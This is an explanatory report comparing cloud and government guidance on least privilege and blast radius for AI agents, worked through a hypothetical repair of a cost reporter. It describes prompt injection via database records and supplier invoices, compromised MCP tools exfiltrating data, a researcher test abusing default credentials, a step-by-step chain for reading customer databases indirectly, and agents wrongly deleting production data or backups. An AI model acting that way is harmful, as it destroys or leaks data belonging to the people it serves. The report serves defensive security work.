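# Limiting what AI agents can touch in production clouds: a comparison of practitioner guidance on least privilege and blast radius

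## Cloud permissions, AI agents and the published advice

A cloud provider rents out computing over the internet. Its customers keep their servers, databases and backups in the provider's data centres and operate them by sending requests, such as to start a server, read a file or delete a database. For most of the cloud's history, people or programs following a fixed script sent these requests. Many customers now let AI agents send them too. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 74% of organisations already run agents that need their own credentials.

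Some of those agents work in production, the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google Cloud, national cyber agencies and companies that sell security products have published advice on what such an agent should be able to access. Nearly all of this advice builds on access controls that clouds had before agents arrived.

### How a cloud decides whether to allow a request

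Every request comes from a principal, which is any human or software identity that a cloud can recognise and grant permissions to. The principal proves who it is with a credential, such as a password, a secret key, a certificate or a short-lived token. Anyone who obtains a working credential can usually act as that principal.

AWS's *How IAM works*, an introduction to its Identity and Access Management system (IAM), lists what a request contains: the action, the resource it targets, the principal, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. The list does not include the purpose of the request, so if an engineer and an agent have the same permissions, IAM gives them the same answer when they ask to delete a database, even if the engineer has thought about it for a week and the agent has misread a log file.

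Clouds manage permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a principal holds or temporarily takes on, and policies, which are written rules about who may do what. The three clouds combine these differently. On Google Cloud, an administrator grants a principal a role through an "allow policy" attached to a resource and cannot grant permissions directly, according to Google Cloud's IAM overview. On Azure, a role assignment links a principal, a role and a scope, which is the set of resources the role covers, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*.

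AWS lets administrators attach a policy to the principal, to the resource, or to both. Within one account, a request succeeds if one of these policies allows it and the other neither allows nor denies it, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. Administrators therefore can't tell what an agent can reach from its role alone, because a policy on a storage bucket may also grant it access.

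Deny rules override allow rules on all three clouds. AWS refuses requests by default and accepts one only if an applicable policy allows it and no policy explicitly denies it. The default refusal generally doesn't apply to the root user, the master login for an account. Azure checks for deny assignments first and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise, it checks the principal's roles and then any conditions attached to them. Google's deny policies block a permission even if a role grants it. AWS and Google also let administrators set a permission ceiling, a limit outside the principal's role that caps its effective permissions regardless of what the role grants.

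Grants add up. Microsoft gives the example of a user who has the Contributor role, which can create and manage resources, across a whole subscription and then receives the Reader role on one resource group inside it. The second grant has no effect. Likewise, giving an agent a read-only role doesn't make it safer if the broader role stays in place.

Cloud resources sit in containers, called accounts on AWS, projects on Google Cloud and subscriptions on Azure. A role granted on a Google Cloud project applies to everything in it, because resources inherit the policies of whatever contains them. Azure's nested scopes work the same way. A request from one AWS account to a resource in another needs permission in both accounts, which makes the account a useful boundary, though one careless grant within an account can still cover many resources.

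### How an agent reaches the cloud

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model used to list steps that a person then carried out one by one. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside systems, to remove this manual work. Its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) defines three parts. The host is the application that contains the model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a program that offers tools and information. An MCP server for file storage might offer one tool that lists files and another that deletes them. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server turns the choice into a request to the cloud.

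The standard has spread quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version on 28 July 2026. Google Cloud says all its services now support MCP by default.

An agent can also skip MCP. If it has a shell (a text interface for running commands), it can run the cloud's command-line program or write a short script that directly calls the cloud's API (the set of requests a service accepts). According to a post on the AWS security blog about MCP access, coding assistants often have a shell alongside their MCP tools, so one agent may have two routes to the same API. Both routes end at the same permission check on the resource, but a rule written only for MCP traffic will not stop a shell command.

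Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that the principal needs one permission to call MCP tools in the project and another for the underlying resource, and that the call fails if either is missing. Whether or not the agent goes through MCP, its request uses someone's credentials, and on a developer's laptop those are often the developer's own.

### An agent repairs a cost reporter

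A hypothetical company runs an online shop from a single production account. One small service in the account, the cost reporter, adds up the company's cloud bills every night. It has stopped working, and the engineer on duty asks an agent to repair it. The billing files have moved to a new folder, but the reporter's settings still point to the old one. The agent has to read the logs, look in the billing folder, read the settings and change one line in them.

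The account holds twelve resources.

| Resource | Number | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reporter (program and settings) | 1 | read, change |
| Cost reporter's logs | 1 | read |
| Billing folder | 1 | read |
| Customer databases, each with 50,000 customers | 4 | nothing |
| Backups, one for each database | 4 | nothing |
| Access settings (the account's roles and policies) | 1 | nothing |

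Suppose each resource has separate permissions to read, change and delete it. Twelve resources then have 36 permissions. The engineer's own role includes all 36, but the repair needs 4.

The 36 permissions are not equally dangerous. A deleted customer database can be recovered from its backup, unless the backup is deleted too. Permission to change the access settings is more dangerous than permission to delete either one, because a principal that has it can grant itself the other 35. Real clouds divide actions much more finely (AWS alone has more than 40 for one kind of resource, the user), so a real count would be far higher.

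### Error, prompt injection and compromised tools

The agent may delete needed data by mistake. The AWS post on MCP access describes a hypothetical agent that analyses storage costs, concludes that busy production data is unused, and deletes it to save money. The agent repairing the cost reporter could reach a similar conclusion about the four backups, because it is reading bills, the backups cost money every night, and no program opens them on an ordinary day.

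An attacker may also steer the agent, without needing a login, through prompt injection. This is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and its data together as text. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a database record that contains an order to forget all previous instructions and call a tool that deletes everything. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies describe phishing emails that induce a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. At the invented company, outside suppliers send some of the billing files, so a sentence in an invoice would be enough to steer the agent.

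The third possibility is a compromised tool, in which case the model may do nothing wrong. AWS describes an MCP server that relies on software an attacker has altered. The altered code uses the agent's credentials to read sensitive data and copies it to a place the attacker controls. Google describes a variant in which a trusted MCP server gains new tools without notice, giving the agent an ability that nobody approved. In the cost reporter's account, altered code like that in the AWS example could copy the records of 200,000 customers.

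AWS, Google and the agencies invented these scenarios as illustrations, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. In each scenario, the agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent with only the 4 permissions the repair needs might break the cost reporter or leak the company's bills, but it could not reach a backup or a customer record unless the reporter had wider access that the agent could use by altering it. With the engineer's 36 permissions, any of the three failures could empty the account.

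### Who gives the advice, and what they sell

None of the published advice is binding, and most of its authors sell something that it recommends.

Least privilege means granting a principal only the permissions its task requires. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, one of AWS's two main texts, is an undated page of the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of design practices for teams that build agents on AWS. AWS classes the page as a best practice and rates the risk of ignoring it as high. The steps rely almost entirely on AWS's own services.

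The other text, also undated, is the security blog post on MCP access by Riggs Goodman III, a principal solution architect at the company. It addresses developers who use coding assistants, teams that host their own agents, and the security staff who govern both. Goodman calls AWS-managed MCP servers the most straightforward option, but he admits that the special controls on those servers do not cover an agent with a shell. That admission deserves some extra trust because it goes against his commercial interest.

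In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked industry how to secure AI agents. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises AWS's reply, then presents Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, as an existing solution.

Google's advice is in its product documentation, which is undated and written for people who build or administer agents on its cloud. *AI security and safety* covers the risks of MCP. The overview of Agent Identity by Google Cloud explains how each agent can have its own principal, which Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents as a new type, distinct from human identities. Such documentation is the best authority on how a product behaves but a much weaker one on whether a customer needs it, and the MCP guidance repeatedly recommends Model Armor, Google's own screening service.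 Google states plainly that its IAM rules for MCP do not apply to MCP servers that Google Cloud does not run.

Microsoft's security blog post on least privilege for agents is aimed at organisations that are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their access controls. The post is carefully worded and promises little, describing practices Microsoft "generally" recommends and controls that "may" reduce harm when customers configure them properly. Microsoft also publishes documentation for Entra Agent ID, which extends its identity service to agents and is aimed at organisations that need to manage large numbers of agent identities. The documentation's key concepts page describes a "blueprint", a template from which an administrator can create many agents with separate identities.

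The most cautious advice comes from governments. Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly produced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The two American agencies that took part, NSA (2026) and CISA (2026), announced it on 30 April and 1 May respectively. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the 30-page document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

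The agencies write for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate parts for those who develop, sell and operate agents. They "strongly recommend" their advice, but it is not binding. They have no product to sell, but their job of preventing failures in systems such as power grids and defence networks shapes their view, and they put containing risk ahead of efficiency. Their guidance would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The cost reporter's repair may or may not qualify, depending largely on whether the agent holds 4 permissions or 36.

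Four of the five people who wrote a September 2026 paper from SANS and AWS work for AWS, so where the paper agrees with AWS's own posts, that is closer to one opinion than to two. The paper is a chapter in an eBook that accompanies a SANS event, according to AWS's *Agentic security*, and is meant for companies that already run agents or are building them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* names the lead authors as Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several of AWS's security products, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at SANS. The other three are AWS specialists. The SANS Institute also lists contributors to the eBook from Google Cloud and Microsoft, and its programme marks sessions at the event as sponsored by each of the three providers.

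Security vendors tend to point out gaps that their own products fill. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers, and it recommends enforcing rules in that gateway that block every tool not expressly allowed. Descope, as relayed by NHI Mgmt Group, argues that Google's agent identities do not determine what each request may do, for which user and with whose approval. This criticism may be fair, but the article that makes it also shows customers how to build agents with Google's and Descope's tools together.

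Sonrai Security sells a "Cloud Permissions Firewall". Its *AI & Agentic Risk Posture Assessment* (2026) reports 5,299 excessive privileges across 219 AWS accounts, but the document is a sample with a blank where the customer's name would go, so the figure may not describe a real customer.

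## Least privilege when an agent's actions cannot be listed in advance

The agent that repairs the cost reporter needs 4 of the account's 36 permissions, but nobody could have identified them before finding the fault. On the night of the failure, the engineer knows only that the reporter has stopped. The cause might be a moved folder, an expired password or a bug in the program, and each repair needs different access. Under least privilege, the engineer should grant only the permissions the task requires, but doesn't yet know which ones those are.

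### The 1975 principle and its assumption

The classic wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on shared computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, gives the reasons, starting with accidents and errors, which do less damage when a program can reach less. This argument holds even if nobody attacks the system. Narrow privileges also leave investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse.

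In one of their examples, an airline lets a reservations clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline can write down both sets of privileges because each job consists of a few known actions. A developer can do the same for an ordinary program by reading its code and noting every request it makes. According to NHI Mgmt Group, least privilege assumes a fairly stable principal whose necessary actions are known when it receives access, and agents break that assumption.

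Even when the engineer knows the fault, there may be more than one smallest set of permissions. Instead of changing the cost reporter's settings, the agent could rename the billing folder to match them, which requires permission to change the folder but not the reporter. Each repair takes a different set of four permissions, so whoever writes the agent's role is also choosing the repair, perhaps without noticing. Renaming the folder might break another program that has already switched to the new name.

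Saltzer and Schroeder saw part of this problem. They considered fixed access rules relatively easy to design but warned that rules become much more complex when running programs can ask to change them.

### Least agency

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2025) compiled its list for agents with more than 100 contributors and released it on 9 December 2025. The list introduced a companion to least privilege called least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs to perform safe, bounded tasks. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes it as giving an agent no more autonomy than the business problem justifies.

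An example in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a separate list about language models, makes the difference clearer. An assistant summarises a person's incoming email using a tool that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the mailbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could prevent this in any of three ways:

- Replace the tool with one that can only read mail.
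- Log in to the mail service with read-only permission.
- Make the user review each message and press "send".

Only the read-only login is least privilege in the strict sense. Least agency also covers the choice of tool and the user's review. For the cost reporter, least privilege means limiting the agent to its 4 permissions, while least agency also means deciding whether it needs a shell and whether it may change the settings without asking.

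The extra questions matter because an agent can do harm using only permissions that it needs. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by a co-lead of OWASP's agent list, describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker persuades the agent that valid records are old, and the agent deletes them and emails the data out. The agent's job includes deleting records and sending email, so removing unneeded permissions would not prevent the attack. Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP lists least agency and least privilege for tools as separate defences against this kind of misuse.

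### AWS's argument from unpredictability

AWS accepts that agents are hard to predict and derives a rule for granting permissions from it. In the AWS post on MCP access, Goodman reasons roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict which calls an agent will make, because it chooses its actions as it runs. Its code shows which tools it has but not which ones it will use, or how.
2. The agent could therefore use any permission it holds, whatever its owner intended.
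3. The owner should therefore set permissions by how much harm would be acceptable if the agent strayed, as well as by what the agent is for.

The claim about prediction is too strong for an agent with a narrow task. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions*, a guide to securing agents on Amazon Bedrock (AWS's service for building AI applications), lists what such an agent needs when it runs, including the one model it calls, the one collection of documents it searches, and the particular functions behind its tools. The order of its calls may vary between runs, but least privilege only requires knowing which permissions it needs, and that set can be short and stable. AWS's own best-practice page tells customers to start an agent with no permissions and add only what each task requires, which they can do only if they can work out what a task requires.

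Goodman's claim better fits an agent with an open-ended job, such as fixing whatever breaks overnight. It also fits an agent with a shell, which can attempt any call, whereas an agent with three narrow tools can make only the calls those tools make.

Agents may be closer to engineers than to the traditional programs Goodman compares them with. Nobody can list in advance what an engineer will do during an outage either, but companies give engineers broad roles because they trust their judgement. As Goodman notes, an agent that borrows such a role lacks that judgement and can make thousands of calls in seconds. An agent thus combines an engineer's unpredictability with a program's speed, and neither trusting it like staff nor reading its code is a complete basis for setting its permissions.

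The second step is only that an agent could use any permission it holds. Goodman sensibly adds that the agent must have a tool capable of making the call, but he doesn't estimate how often agents stray. An engineer can act on the mere possibility of losing every customer database along with its backup, but the odds matter more when the possible loss is a garbled log file, and the rule gives no way to estimate them.

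The rule understates the danger in one respect. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own access isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the file's access rules, or change who is allowed to change them. The owner of an agent therefore has to count the access it could grant itself, as with the access settings in the cost reporter's account. This is why AWS wants a permission ceiling on every agent role.

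The conclusion is the most useful part of the argument because it applies even when the task is unclear. An engineer who doesn't know why the cost reporter stopped can still decide that no repair justifies deleting a backup, and that leaving the reporter broken would be tolerable. Need still matters alongside harm, because otherwise the agent could collect many kinds of access that looked harmless but served no purpose.

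A permission is hard to judge when the task needs it but its misuse would be intolerable. Goodman doesn't forbid agents from writing or deleting, but he wants the owner to consider which resources the permission covers and what safeguards surround it. He doesn't say how much harm is acceptable. A company that judged every permission by its worst conceivable use would probably never let an agent change anything important, so in practice someone also has to weigh how likely that use is.

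### Ways of finding the minimum

AWS, Microsoft and Google all tell customers to keep permissions small, but they start from different places.

To audit an agent that already has a role, AWS recommends generating a policy from recorded use. AWS CloudTrail logs the requests that principals make in an account, and IAM Access Analyzer turns the log into a policy that allows the actions it finds there.

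Microsoft advises building roles around the smallest meaningful tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around teams or departments. If an agent both gathers evidence and makes repairs, each activity should have its own role or its own tools. Microsoft also advises limiting each role by resource, type of data and operation. This takes more thought than generating a policy from a log, but it can be done before the agent has run.

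Read-only access is a simpler starting point. In the AWS post, Goodman tells customers to default to it where possible, since many analysis and reporting tasks never require writing or deleting. It prevents the agent from destroying anything directly, but the agent can still leak any data it can read.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* recommends three basic roles to cover what any agent needs to run. They let the agent call a model and keep its memory, use the project's quota, and reach basic Google Cloud functions. Google suggests granting common roles like these to all the agents in a project at once, because that is easier, and then giving individual agents narrow access to sensitive resources such as data. The shared grant can be in place before an agent exists, so any overly broad permission in it also applies to agents created later. The basic roles don't cover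 the access an agent needs for its particular task, which is harder to determine.

These starting points give quite different results for the cost reporter. The third row of the table is based on a hypothetical case in which AWS's tool generated a policy from a week of tests. During those tests, the agent completed the repair and also read two customer databases.

| Starting point | Permissions granted | Needed for the repair | Not needed |
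|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own role | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| Read-only access to the whole account | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Policy generated from the test week | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| One role for diagnosis and one for repair | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read-only access would let the agent read the records of all 200,000 customers but not change the one line that needs changing. The two task-based roles grant exactly the access needed, but only because the person who wrote them already knew what was wrong. Before the diagnosis, the engineer could safely have written only the first role, which lets the agent read the reporter, its logs and the billing folder. This is a good reason to follow Microsoft's advice and keep the two roles separate, because the engineer can write the repair role after the agent reports what it found.

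### Whether past use is a sound baseline

A generated policy describes what an agent did, but the owner wants to know what the agent should be able to do next. The policy may include actions the agent should not be allowed to repeat and omit others it should be allowed to take.

The log may contain too much. Sonrai Security points out that if it covers development and testing, the policy will reflect how the team built the agent rather than how it should run. Sonrai sells a competing product, but the objection follows from how the method works. A log of successful calls also doesn't show which calls were proper. If a poisoned invoice had led the agent to read a customer database during the test week, a policy generated from that week's log would let it do so again.

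It may also contain too little. Sonrai's rule is that an agent doesn't need a permission it hasn't used for 60 to 90 days. That seems reasonable for the cost reporter, which does the same thing every night. It would be a poor rule for an agent that restores databases from backups, since a well-run company might go a year without needing a restore and then need one urgently.

Past use is therefore a sound baseline to the extent that the next task resembles earlier ones. A narrow agent's tasks often do, though a developer could probably have listed what that agent needs without a log. The log is least informative for open-ended agents, whose owners most need help deciding what access to grant.

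NHI Mgmt Group instead suggests that the owner reduce the agent's permissions in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, and check whether the agent can still finish its job. If it can, the original access was too broad. Unlike a log, this directly tests which permissions the agent needs, although it too covers only the tasks that someone thinks to try.

The advisers mainly recommend reviewing an agent's permissions repeatedly. AWS recommends quarterly reviews to find and remove unused access. Microsoft recommends regular reviews and requires new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. Sonrai Security recommends reviewing permissions whenever a tool or integration is added.

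Scheduled reviews and re-approval after a change catch different mistakes. A permission that someone adds the day after a quarterly review can stay for three months, and an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. Re-approval when an agent changes "materially" is quicker, but someone has to notice the change, and Microsoft doesn't define the term. A user can also give an agent a different task by typing a new request. The role, tools and written workflow stay the same, so nothing prompts a review. For agents that take such requests, a review would come too late, so the owner has to decide in advance how much harm would be acceptable, as Goodman proposes.

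### How an agent's access grows

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that nobody decided to grant as a whole. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad Reader role because it is quick to set up and the agent only needs to read. The agent proves useful, so the team asks it to fix the problems it finds. This requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft calls this growth quiet, incremental and rarely revisited.

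The cost reporter's account shows how large the last step can be. A Reader role over the whole account holds 12 permissions. The agent needs one more permission, to change the reporter, before it can repair it. A hurried engineer who assigns a ready-made administrator role adds 24. Both choices get the agent working again and look the same to the engineer.

Access errors can also lead people to grant agents broader permissions. When a cloud refuses a request, the agent stops and someone has to deal with the error. Sonrai Security describes a developer who meets such an error on a Friday afternoon and attaches a policy giving full access to Bedrock "just to unblock things". The policy is likely to stay attached. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after an error without investigating whether the agent had a legitimate reason for the request.

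AWS is right to insist on this, because an error can have different causes. The owner may have made the role too narrow, the agent may have misunderstood its task, or an attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. If the agent repairing the cost reporter tries to delete a backup and is denied, the role has worked as the engineer intended. A developer who responds by granting the permission removes that protection.

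Permissions mostly grow rather than shrink, for a reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975. They argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because people quickly notice a mistake that blocks them, while a mistake that lets too much through may go unnoticed in normal use. Teams therefore get complaints when an agent has too few permissions, but may not notice that it has too many until something goes wrong. Reviews are meant to catch the excess, but a busy team can postpone a review much more easily than it can ignore an error message.

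Microsoft and Sonrai describe patterns they regard as common but give no figures for how often they occur. The mechanism is plausible even without figures, and the remedy takes little effort. After an error, the team finds out what the agent was trying to do, then adds the one permission it lacked or none.

### Defaults that no customer chose

In the cases discussed so far, someone at the company wrote the agent's role. A cloud provider can also give an agent permissions by default, and the customer may not know they exist.

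*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a service that runs customers' agents on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. Each agent relied on an account that Google manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. This account is called a service agent, though it is not an AI agent. Unit 42 found that it had far more access than it needed.

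The researchers deployed an agent with a tool they had designed to expose the account's credentials. With those credentials, they could read all the data in the storage buckets of the customer's project, whatever the agent's purpose. They could also download restricted software from Google's side of the service. The scope of the account's tokens also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow it. However, using those services would have required a separate permission, which Google does not grant by default.

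Unit 42 ran this test in a controlled environment and describes only its own researchers exploiting the flaw. The title of OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry dated 31 March in a monitor of AI incidents, could suggest a real attack. An attacker would first have had to get a malicious agent deployed or take over an existing one. Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, also sells products against this kind of risk. Even so, the test is stronger evidence than the invented scenarios in the providers' guidance, because the researchers used the excess permissions.

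It was also the second such finding in three months. In January, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reported that default configurations in two parts of Vertex AI let low-privilege users take on the more powerful roles of service agents.

Google responded to Unit 42 by revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how, and by changing the process for deploying agents. It recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, with only the permissions their agent needs. It also confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the software images that Google runs in production. Unit 42 does not report that Google cut the service agent's default permissions. Customers therefore have to know about the default and replace it, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should start from nothing.

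Google Cloud's current documentation describes a narrower starting point. An agent that runs under its own identity can by default reach its own logs, metrics, sessions and memories, the models it calls, and isolated spaces for running code. Access to the company's data requires a separate grant. Google also ties the agent's credentials to the place where it runs, so a thief cannot normally use them elsewhere, but a manipulated agent could still misuse its permissions from inside.

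The customer must select this identity when creating the agent. Agents without it run as a service agent or an ordinary service account, and the page does not list what the service agent may do. A careful team could therefore write a minimal role for its agent and still overlook the account the agent actually uses. The team can check this in the "effectiveIdentity" field of each deployed agent, which shows the principal it runs as.

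## What blast radius means and how it is estimated

Blast radius is the harm that could follow if one agent, identity or credential failed or someone misused it. It depends on the agent's privileges, what the company keeps in the cloud and how the company uses it. For example, permission to delete a storage bucket looks the same in a policy whether the bucket holds old holiday photos or the only record of unpaid orders. An administrator can therefore look up an agent's privileges but has to estimate its blast radius.

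A Microsoft community post on Azure agents conflates an agent's permissions with the harm it can cause when it states that role-based access control "defines the maximum blast radius". Roles do limit the agent's direct requests, since Azure refuses any request they don't allow, but they don't limit the harm that follows from an allowed request. For example, a role that lets an agent change only one settings file doesn't limit how that change affects the programs that read the file.

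### Why the same permissions can do different amounts of harm

Suppose two agents at different companies have identically worded roles, each with permission to change and delete one database. One database feeds a chart that managers look at once a month. The other feeds an online checkout, so deleting it would stop every sale until someone restored it.

An agent's speed also affects its blast radius. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Blast Radius* (2026), an article from a security vendor, suggests limits such as 30 calls a minute and 500 records per query. At the online shop with the broken cost reporter, an agent under both limits would need 400 queries, or about 13 minutes, to copy all 200,000 customers' records. Without the limit on calls, it could finish in seconds. The slower agent does less harm only if somebody notices within 13 minutes and can stop it. Entrust's *Why Agentic AI Expands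 Blast Radius and How Identity Limits It* (2026), from a company that sells identity products, adds that a person who makes a mistake usually stops, gets confused or asks a colleague, while an agent follows its plan until something outside interrupts it.

Some harm is also easier to undo. The shop can restore a deleted database from its backup, but it can't recall customer records that have reached an attacker. Restoring the database still takes work, and Entrust counts that effort as part of the blast radius. By that measure, an agent that deletes a database has a smaller blast radius at a company that has practised restoring it than at one that has never tried.

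### How the advisers use the term

AWS mostly uses the term "scope of impact" for blast radius. When Goodman applies his rule about acceptable harm in the AWS post on MCP access, he looks mainly at what the permission covers, such as buckets, paths and tables. This makes the rule manageable for someone writing a policy, but he gives little help in finding what else in the company depends on those tables.

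The Five Eyes agencies are more concerned with an agent that is already running. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends containment mechanisms that "limit the blast radius of unexpected behaviours". It doesn't define blast radius, but it tells operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact and also by likelihood and reversibility, which a list of permissions leaves out.

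Vendors define blast radius most broadly. Obsidian Security includes every record an agent can read, every action it can take, every system it can trigger and every other agent it can call. It divides these into "data reach" and "action reach", and advises customers to measure both by what the agent can actually do instead of what its settings suggest. In one of its examples, an administrator builds an agent that always runs with the administrator's credentials. An employee without access to the sales database can then get records from it by asking the agent.

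Entrust similarly counts everything an agent can cause across the workflows it touches. On this view, the blast radius can grow while the agent's own permissions stay the same. For example, if a company stops having a manager check an agent's refund requests and lets another program approve them, the agent can give away more money than before.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) applies the term "blast radius" to a credential, because anyone who controls one of Microsoft's identity templates can act as every agent made from it, up to 250 in each customer organisation.

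The vendors' broad definition is the most useful for finding danger but the hardest to apply. Obsidian calls blast radius the "one number" that predicts how bad an incident will get but offers no formula for it. It also says that roughly 90% of agents have more access than they need, without explaining how it got that figure. Obsidian claims that before agents, a stolen role could touch only the resources it covered. This is also doubtful, because a stolen role with permission to change access rules could always reach further, as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example showed in 1975.

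### An estimate for the cost reporter

The cost reporter's account has few enough resources to count by hand. This example assumes that the four backups are the only spare copies of anything in the account. A loss is permanent if the agent can destroy a resource and every copy of it. The table includes a role between the engineer's and the narrow one. This middle role has all the engineer's permissions except those to change or delete the backups and the access settings.

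| Role | Permissions | Can read | Can change | Can delete | Can destroy permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's role | 36 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Engineer's role with backups and access settings protected | 26 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Narrow role for the repair | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number of permissions in a role is a poor guide to its blast radius. The middle role has 10 fewer permissions than the engineer's, which reduces the number of resources that could be permanently lost from twelve to three. The agent could still delete every customer database, but the company could restore them, except for changes made since the last backup. Removing a different 10 permissions, such as those to read ten of the resources, would leave all twelve at risk of permanent loss, because an agent can delete a database without reading it.

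The narrow role includes no permission to delete, but it still allows one permanent loss. The agent needs permission to change the reporter's settings, and in this account the same permission lets it overwrite the reporter's program, which would destroy the program just as deleting it would.

These counts give a log file the same weight as a database of 50,000 customers. They also cover only what the agent could destroy, not what it could disclose. With the middle role, the agent could leak all 200,000 customer records, which the company could never undo, even if every database survived, so the table would understate the harm this role could do.

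The counts also exclude anything outside the account. Suppose the company has a budgeting program elsewhere that reads the reporter's nightly total and pauses the shop's advertising when costs are too high. An agent with only the narrow role could enter the wrong folder, count some bills twice and so cause the program to pause the advertising. The agent's policy doesn't show this risk, so somebody has to find it by asking who uses the reporter's output.

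The agencies' classification helps in estimating likelihood, which the table also omits. A wrong line in the settings is fairly likely, does limited damage and is easy to correct if someone kept the old line. Deleting a database and its backup is much less likely but could end the business. The agencies give no scale for weighing one against the other, and any single score would hide the difference. The engineer would probably learn more from a short list of the worst plausible outcomes, with who would notice each and how long recovery would take.

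### Permissions that are dangerous together

A reviewer who considers each permission separately could have good reasons for letting an agent delete a database and for letting it delete old backups, and so approve two permissions that together can destroy the data.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a business agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the agent can combine what it learns in one system with what it can do in another, and so take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft warns that the real risk often comes from several "reasonable" roles that together enable a harmful chain of actions. It recommends tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions but doesn't explain what the tools should look for.

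Such a chain can start from the narrow role in the cost reporter's account. The reporter is a program with its own role, and suppose someone once gave it read access to the whole account because that was quick. A manipulated agent could then proceed as follows:

1. It uses its permission to change the reporter to add a few lines of code that open the customer databases.
2. The reporter runs that night with its own role, reads the records and writes them into its logs.
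3. The agent uses its permission to read the logs.

The agent has read the customer databases without permission to read any of them. The repair needs all four of the agent's permissions, so removing unneeded ones would not prevent this. The company would have to limit the reporter's role to the billing folder, or store the settings separately so that the agent could change them without touching the program.

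Other agents can extend an agent's reach in the same way. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose outputs other agents come to trust. An attacker takes over a tool in its workflow that would seem low-risk if assessed alone, and through it gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without raising an alert.

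The agencies conclude that analysing one component at a time is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers in the interactions between parts of a system. The method suits the problem, but it is a lot of work for a small team. The engineer's 36 permissions alone form 630 pairs, not counting longer chains or the roles of other programs. Most teams will need software to search for known bad combinations, or a simple rule that catches the worst of them.

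### The rule against three capabilities in one agent

The chapter by SANS and AWS contains such a rule. Help Net Security reports that the chapter advises against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warned users of language models about the same combination on 16 June 2025, over a year before the chapter appeared.

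The rule works because stealing data through prompt injection requires all three: untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, sensitive data for the agent to take, and an external connection to send it out.

At the shop, the suppliers' billing files are the untrusted content. With the engineer's role, the agent can also read every customer record, and a shell with internet access would let it send those records out. The narrow role removes access to the customer records but not to the company's own bills. None of the account's 36 permissions concerns internet access, so to check the rule, the engineer would have to look at the agent's tools and network connection as well as its role.

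The rule covers less than blast radius does, since an agent that satisfies it may still be able to destroy everything in the account. Malicious instructions in an invoice could cause the agent to delete a database without sending any data outside the company. The agent could also delete it by mistake, without any attacker.

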